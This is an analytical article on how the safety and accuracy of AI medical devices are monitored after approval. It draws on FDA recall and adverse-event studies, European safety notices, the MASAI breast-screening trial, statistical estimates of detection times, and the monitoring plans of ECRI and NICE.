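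Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One was a complaint that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled fetal body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. The share of reports in which AI was at fault could be higher or lower than 8%, because some of the 115 problems will have been in ordinary code, and a nurse who does not know that a device contains AI is unlikely to mention an algorithm.

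Babic and colleagues want FDA to ask manufacturers for quarterly reports on a device's performance and on significant changes to its training data or conditions of use. These reports would suit AI better than individual incident reports because they could reveal a decline across many patients. But a manufacturer may not know about some of these changes, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different group of patients.

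### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence than an injury report, because the company has decided that something needs correcting. This is true even when the remedy is only a software update, as it was for TruDi.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of FDA's recall database for all 950 AI devices then on the agency's list. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. The study counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately, which gave 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them, and delays or losses of function caused 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to have much to do with a model's predictions. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved.

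Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues were comparing how early the recalls came, though Tuoi Tre News describes the result as twice the recall rate. Only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within their first year.

Part of the difference is probably due to the devices being newer. FDA had cleared many of them only a year or two before the search, so the search could not count any recalls that came later. The comparison figure comes from a study of devices authorised between 2008 and 2017, most of which probably had more time to be recalled.

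Recalls do not seem to be more common for AI devices than for others. Lin and colleagues found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. This is mildly reassuring about faults that people notice and report, but much less so about wrong predictions, which often go unreported. The comparison is also limited because many AI devices are software, with no battery to overheat or part to break.

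### Missing studies, or more hardware?

Most importantly, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Clinical validation means testing the device on patient data or in a clinical trial. If missing validation caused the recalls, FDA would have a strong reason to demand more evidence before clearance, as the researchers suggest.

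The analysis adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the product was software alone or included hardware. A scanner with built-in AI has cables, motors and a power supply, any of which can lead to a recall, and its maker might have less reason to run a clinical study of one software feature. Hardware could then explain both the missing study and the recall.

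Ren and colleagues tested this with 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and counted 43 as recalled. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a device and 2.1% of the standalone software. Before any adjustment, devices with a clinical study also had a lower recall rate, at 2.6%, compared with 7.8% for devices whose summaries stated that there had been no clinical study.

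Hardware alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose, with invented shares, that 60% of the devices without a study included hardware and only 10% of those with one did. If recalls depended on hardware and nothing else, at 12% with it and 2% without, the expected recall rates would be:

- Without a study: 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%
- With a study: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%

These are close to the real figures, although the studies made no difference in the example.

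When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors, the link between recalls and clinical evidence became much weaker. The hazard of a recall, roughly the risk at any given moment, was 1.39 times as high for devices whose public documents did not say whether there had been a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one. The researchers still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors because they accepted an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence, which is a low bar for changing FDA policy. The result for hardware was much clearer, with a hazard 4.45 times as high and an interval from 1.92 to 10.66.

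The model may also have adjusted for too much, because it included the problems reported for each device, such as unexpected outputs. If weak validation causes those problems, holding them constant would hide some of its effect on recalls. A modest link between missing studies and recalls therefore remains plausible, but these data do not establish it.

Lee and colleagues found an even stronger link between recalls and ownership. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. Large listed companies make many of the scanners and other machines, so hardware could be part of the explanation here too.

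Problems with how people use a device may deserve more attention than they get. Ren and colleagues found reports of such problems for 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. Their estimate of the added risk was large but very uncertain. An earlier analysis of MAUDE, which Babic and colleagues cite, also found that problems with how people used AI devices were especially likely to cause harm. A maker can miss these problems in a study that runs the algorithm on stored images, because nobody uses the product during the study.

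### What Europe publishes

In Europe the public mostly sees field safety notices, in which a company tells its customers about a corrective action, rather than the incident reports that manufacturers send to the authorities. National regulators post the notices on their own websites. Ren and colleagues searched them with a program that collects notices from 18 countries, 16 of them EU members. They looked for the makers and names of the same 903 devices and got 909 matches, of which 686 were relevant. After they removed duplicates, 179 notices remained.

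25 devices appeared only in the European notices, 36 only in MAUDE, and 16 in both. Searching MAUDE alone would have missed about a third of the devices with a known problem. But the search started from FDA's list, so it could not find AI devices sold only in Europe.

American recalls were more common among devices with a European notice. Seven of the 25 devices that appeared only in the notices had a recall, compared with six of the 36 that appeared only in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues sensibly see this as a reason to combine the sources, but the difference does not show that a notice gives early warning of a recall. A company that corrects a fault worldwide may issue a notice in Europe and a recall in the United States for the same problem. The researchers also counted any notice up to August 2024, so some notices may have come after the recall.

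MAUDE contains thousands of unverified complaints, including many that turn out to be user error. A European notice, by contrast, records a company's decision to act, so an incident that the company investigated and dismissed may leave no public record. The EU's Medical Device Regulation provides for a central database, EUDAMED, that would make the notices public in one place. The regulation also provides for an appropriate level of public access to other safety data, but does not specify how much of the incident reports that includes.

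### A channel for AI errors

Neither system is designed for software that is not legally a medical device, such as most of the AI scribes that draft doctors' notes. In August 2026 the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI opened a reporting channel for errors in any AI tool used in patient care. The channel is part of a network that has collected reports about medical technology since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report wrong outputs and near misses as well as injuries. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators if they identify a risk.

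This avoids two of MAUDE's problems, because a wrong output can be reported even if it does not qualify as a malfunction, and someone other than the manufacturer examines it. However, reporting is voluntary and ECRI will not know how often people use each tool, so its reports cannot provide error rates either.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Errors that nobody recognises cannot be reported. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were scribes (37%), followed by decision support in health records and chatbots or similar assistants (31% each). The sample is too small and specialised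 to estimate how common errors are in American hospitals.

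## Measuring medical AI after it reaches hospitals

Injury reports and recalls seldom reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, so someone has to check for it directly. Researchers can run a trial comparing patients treated with and without the software, and hospitals and manufacturers can monitor its results in ordinary use. Breast screening shows what each method can find, because a very large trial has tested AI there and cancers are rare enough to make monitoring hard.

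### A trial with 106,000 women

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Unlike ChestLink, the software never cleared an image without a radiologist.

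Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
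| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Double reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so roughly 880 of every 1,000 mammograms must have had only one reader.

The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, defining "much worse" as 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly meets the goal but does not establish a reduction. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive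 ones (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening, so the published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

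Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the other 65 or so probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Radiologists may find many of those counterparts at the next screening, in which case the AI group got an earlier diagnosis. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and treating them would do harm for no benefit. Two years of follow-up cannot separate these explanations. Earlier diagnosis looks more likely for most of the extra cancers, because they were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

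The improvement held across age groups and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

Few medical AI products have evidence like this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices FDA had authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three of the 1,357 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde's count probably misses some trials, since Lin and colleagues found prospective data for more devices in a smaller set. Even MASAI measured interval cancers as a stand-in for deaths, rather than deaths themselves.

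### What a trial cannot tell a hospital

Monitoring normally has no comparison group, so it can show that results changed but often not why. If a hospital starts using the same software and finds 29% more cancers than the year before, the women may have been older, more of them may have missed their previous appointment, or the hospital may have bought better scanners. Researchers could attribute the difference in MASAI to AI support because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without it.

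A trial's results, by contrast, go out of date. The last woman joined MASAI more than three years before the final results came out, and a hospital buying AI today may get a newer version and use it with different scanners. If the hospital has only one radiologist read each mammogram, the AI would also save less work, and the trial's comparison with two readers would not apply.

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting mostly involves connecting the software to existing IT systems. But a successful connection does not show that the software is accurate at the new site, and the accuracy of Epic's sepsis alarm varied widely from site to site.

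### From scanner settings to later diagnoses

A hospital can monitor four kinds of data, and the quickest to collect are the least conclusive. Suppose a screening clinic replaces its mammography machines.

Monitoring can start with the inputs, such as the women's ages, the scanner model and the brightness of the images. These would reveal the new machines on the first day, but would not show whether the software still worked as well with them.

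The clinic can check the software's outputs next. Say it reads 1,000 mammograms a month and the software normally gives 80 of them a high risk score. With only chance variation, the count would fall between about 63 and 97 in most months. If the software gives 120 high scores in the first month with the new machines, something has almost certainly changed, and the clinic can start investigating within weeks. But the extra 40 could be false alarms, or they could include cancers the software used to miss. A steady count doesn't prove the software is safe either, because it could be flagging more healthy women while missing more cancers.

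The third measure is how often clinicians agree with the software. If radiologists used to overrule it on 5% of mammograms and now overrule it on 15%, it may be making more errors. This measure is only useful if radiologists form their own opinions, because those who defer to the software will keep agreeing with it even if it gets worse. A tumour that both miss also counts as agreement.

A clinic can check directly whether the software was right only by comparing its output with later diagnoses. A missed breast cancer may be diagnosed two years after the mammogram and at another hospital, so the clinic needs a link to a cancer registry or to other hospitals' records. For sepsis or a stroke, the diagnosis is usually clear within days.

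### Why one clinic may wait for years

Even with perfect records, a clinic needs enough cancers to tell a real fall in sensitivity from bad luck. Suppose the software's sensitivity has been 90% and the clinic wants to notice a drop to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and a 20% chance of overlooking the drop if it has happened. In statistical terms, this is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of confirmed cancers needed is approximately:

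n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With 0.9 and 0.8, the two terms in the bracket are 0.588 and 0.336, so n is 86. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer, the clinic must screen about 17,000 women to include 86 with cancer. The table assumes that each clinic screens 5,000 women a year.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Women screened | One clinic | 40 clinics together |
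|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 4,800 | 1 year | 9 days |
| 80% | 86 | 17,200 | 3.4 years | 1 month |
| 85% | 316 | 63,200 | 13 years | 4 months |

These times leave out the wait of up to two years for interval cancers to appear. The five per 1,000 is also an assumption. The MASAI figures, counting interval cancers, imply about seven per 1,000, which would reduce the 17,000 to about 12,000.

The table is too optimistic in treating the original 90% as known exactly. A clinic that has to estimate it from its own earlier patients needs about 200 cancers from before the change and another 200 from after it. Checking more often produces more false alarms. A clinic that ran a separate 5% test on each month's new data would expect one about every 20 months, even if the software had not changed.

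Pooling data from many clinics provides enough cases to detect a fault that affects them all, such as a bad software update, but it can hide a local fault. If sensitivity drops to 80% at one clinic because of its new machines and stays at 90% at the other 39, the average is still 89.75%. Finding a local fault also requires comparing the clinics with one another, but a single clinic will have so few cancers that only a very large drop would stand out. For local faults, hospitals therefore rely heavily on the data on inputs and outputs, which are available sooner but are less conclusive.

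### Who should do the measuring

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* was for discussion only and proposed no change in policy. The questions covered performance metrics, sources of data, the events that should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

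Device makers mostly answered that FDA already has the tools it needs. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes AdvaMed, the main industry group, as opposing new frameworks "uniquely for AI". The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties that every maker already has under the quality rules, such as collecting feedback, handling complaints, dealing with faulty products and making improvements. Olympus, an endoscope maker, said makers already study device logs and complaints.

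They are right that a quality system is a sensible place for a monitoring plan, because a company that already investigates complaints doesn't need a second department to investigate a fall in accuracy. But complaints are as poor a way to discover that fall as injury reports. No duty on the association's list specifically requires measuring sensitivity against later diagnoses. A maker could measure it under the existing rules, but a less diligent competitor could probably avoid doing so.

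In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association wrote that sellers must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity" of their tools. It asked FDA for standards that would set performance metrics, define which results call for further evaluation, and require makers to tell users how well a device is working. Monitoring would range from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk class. The association also wants injury reports to have fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between a hospital's patients and those in the training data.

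The association's best argument is about staffing. Some rural hospitals and hospitals serving poor areas have nobody to run a monitoring programme, and the association says many of them have not adopted AI for that reason. Requiring every hospital to monitor its AI could keep the software out of places that are short of specialists. The association also suggests that FDA could clear several uses of a product in one application if the maker submitted a detailed monitoring plan. FDA has since raised a similar trade for generative AI, in which it would accept less early evidence in exchange for more monitoring later.

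The association's request to exempt decision-support software from monitoring rules is harder to accept. The association argues that hospitals often build such tools for short-term problems, perhaps for six months, and that the rules would delay them. That is reasonable for a temporary reminder about flu vaccinations, but Epic's first sepsis alarm, which hospitals used without clearance, also needed monitoring.

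In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose a narrower scheme that would add surveillance only for devices that are unpredictable and pose at least a medium risk of harm. They call a device unpredictable if the same input can produce different outputs, either immediately or after some time. Other devices would stay under the ordinary safety rules.

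They recommend two methods. If a device adapts as it analyses new data, the maker's original test data would be run through it again at intervals that lengthen as long as the results stay stable. This takes little extra work because the test cases and their correct answers already exist. If the unpredictability is built into the program, hospitals' record systems would collect data on its errors and safety events, and hospitals using the same device would share summary results in a registry. Participation would be voluntary, and the authors expect makers to join partly for fear of lawsuits.

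Focusing on dangerous products makes sense when money and staff are short, and FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources for much wider surveillance. But the unpredictability test seems to leave out the most common kind of drift. After a clinic changes its scanners, a locked mammography model can miss more cancers even though it still gives exactly the same results on the original test images. Coleman and Pencina recognise that local patients and working habits affect performance and would therefore compare hospitals, but apparently only for devices that already meet their first condition.

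The three camps argue mainly about cost, but access to data also limits what any of them could do alone. The maker knows when the software changed and can see results from many customers, but it usually cannot see which patients later turned out to have cancer, because that information is in hospital records and cancer registries. A hospital has the diagnoses but too few of them. Makers could reasonably pay for the monitoring and act on the results, while hospitals supply the diagnoses and an independent body combines them.

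### A year of data from volunteer hospitals

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), the nonprofit with the new reporting channel for AI errors, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

The fullest public description of the plan is a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), which is based on an American trade magazine. Hospitals that join a Clinical AI Advisory Group will provide 12 months of data from devices they use, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. The results will go into a public online tool with performance dashboards, so that regulators, makers and hospitals can spot problems early.

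The laboratory tests can detect a change in the software, and the hospital data a change in the patients or the equipment.

The dashboards will reveal more about products that many hospitals use. Suppose 20 hospitals with the same mammography software each screen 5,000 women a year. Together they would have about 500 cancers, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share the software finds. Each hospital alone would have about 25, enough to detect only a fall to around 70%. Twelve months is also too short for most interval cancers to appear. The first results will probably be more useful for software that detects strokes or broken bones, because doctors soon learn whether it was right.

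The hospitals that volunteer may not be typical. Those with a data team will find it easiest to join, and they may also be the best at installing AI and noticing its faults. If small rural hospitals stay out, the dashboards could overstate how well a product works in the places least able to check it.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, discussed the contract at a conference in November but did not give its timetable, its value or the names of hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Yesil writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) that recruitment will continue until March 2027. If data collection starts only after that, there will not be a full year of data before spring 2028.

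### Two years to prove themselves in the NHS

Britain is trying to get the evidence by making its collection a condition of using new products. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use, published draft guidance on 23 October 2026 about AI that helps radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. The guidance would let NHS hospitals use five products for two years while they gather more evidence. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, NICE said two others, hProstate and mdProstate, need more research first.

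Measuring a product in hospitals is a separate step from certifying it. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* explains that NICE considers products for early use only if they already have regulatory approval. The draft therefore treats approval as a reason to begin measuring a product in ordinary hospitals. The two-year period is still to come, although Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) describes the recommendation as following it.

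During that time, the five products need evidence of their accuracy in real clinics and their effects on the number of biopsies, the wait for a biopsy and a diagnosis, radiologists' workload, and patient outcomes. These effects matter because many prostate tumours grow so slowly that doctors only need to watch them. Software that found more tumours could lead to more biopsies without helping anyone live longer. Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist at Queen Mary University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan* that the evidence "remains limited" and that good performance at spotting abnormalities is not the same as better outcomes.

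Two years may be enough to measure accuracy, because doctors order these scans for men they already suspect of having cancer. If 30 of every 100 men had a cancer that needed treatment (an invented figure), a hospital would reach 86 cases after about 290 scans, compared with 17,000 in breast screening. However, a man whose scan looks clear may never have a biopsy, so the hospital could overlook cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. The plan will produce better evidence if hospitals also follow men with clear scans, or compare sites that start using the software at different times.

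NICE has used the same approach for five products that look for polyps during a colonoscopy. The NHS has four years to collect evidence on them, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. The guidance on prostate scans was still a draft in early December.

The condition gives makers a strong reason to supply evidence, because they could lose a product's NHS customers if they don't. It will work only if NICE is willing to withdraw support from software that radiologists have used for two years and may now rely on.

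### Does the radiologist catch the mistake?

NICE's chief medical officer, Adrian Hayter, told Healthcare Today that the prostate tools would "support, not replace, radiologists", who would review both the scan and the AI's result. Makers of many other devices rely on the same safeguard. How much it protects patients depends on how well clinicians catch the software's errors, and requiring them to review its results does not guarantee that they will.

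Software might miss ten of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone might find 80 of the 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, the radiologist would find eight of the ten that the software missed, leaving two undetected. But the same faint tumours may be hard for both to detect, and an unmarked image may reassure a tired radiologist. The radiologist might then find only three of the ten, leaving seven women without a diagnosis. In both cases the hospital could truthfully report that a radiologist had reviewed every image.

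MASAI provides some indirect evidence that radiologists did not rely too heavily on the software. False alarms did not increase, as they should have if radiologists had trusted the software's marks too readily. Interval cancers should have increased if radiologists had relied too much on the absence of a mark, and the trial's results make a rise of more than 18% unlikely. But the results measure the combined performance of radiologists and software, so they don't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. Radiologists may also read more carefully when they know they are being studied.

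Ordinary practice gives a radiologist few chances to learn how the software fails. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 25 cancers, and software with 90% sensitivity will miss two or three of them. Schabacker said at the November conference that a hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray, but it can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to decide what the reviewer should check and to audit whether the check works.

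A hospital can audit how well radiologists catch the software's errors by slipping old mammograms with cancers the software missed into their normal workload. If radiologists found 30 of 50 such cancers, the hospital would estimate that review catches about 60% of these errors, give or take 14 percentage points. That estimate is rough, but waiting for one reader to meet 50 such cancers by chance would take 20 years. Radiologists can also record their own opinion on a random sample of mammograms before they see the software's. The hospital can then count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's opinion, and how often they did the reverse. Both methods take up radiologists' time, which the software is usually meant to save.

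Hospitals also have to act on their audits. Schabacker urged them to decide before installation who can override a device immediately, who can suspend it across a department, and who can declare it safe to use again. Yesil also mentions an accreditation scheme for radiology AI, which could help if its inspectors asked departments to name those people and produce their latest audit. Otherwise a radiologist who notices that the software has begun to miss tumours may stop trusting it while colleagues keep using it as before.
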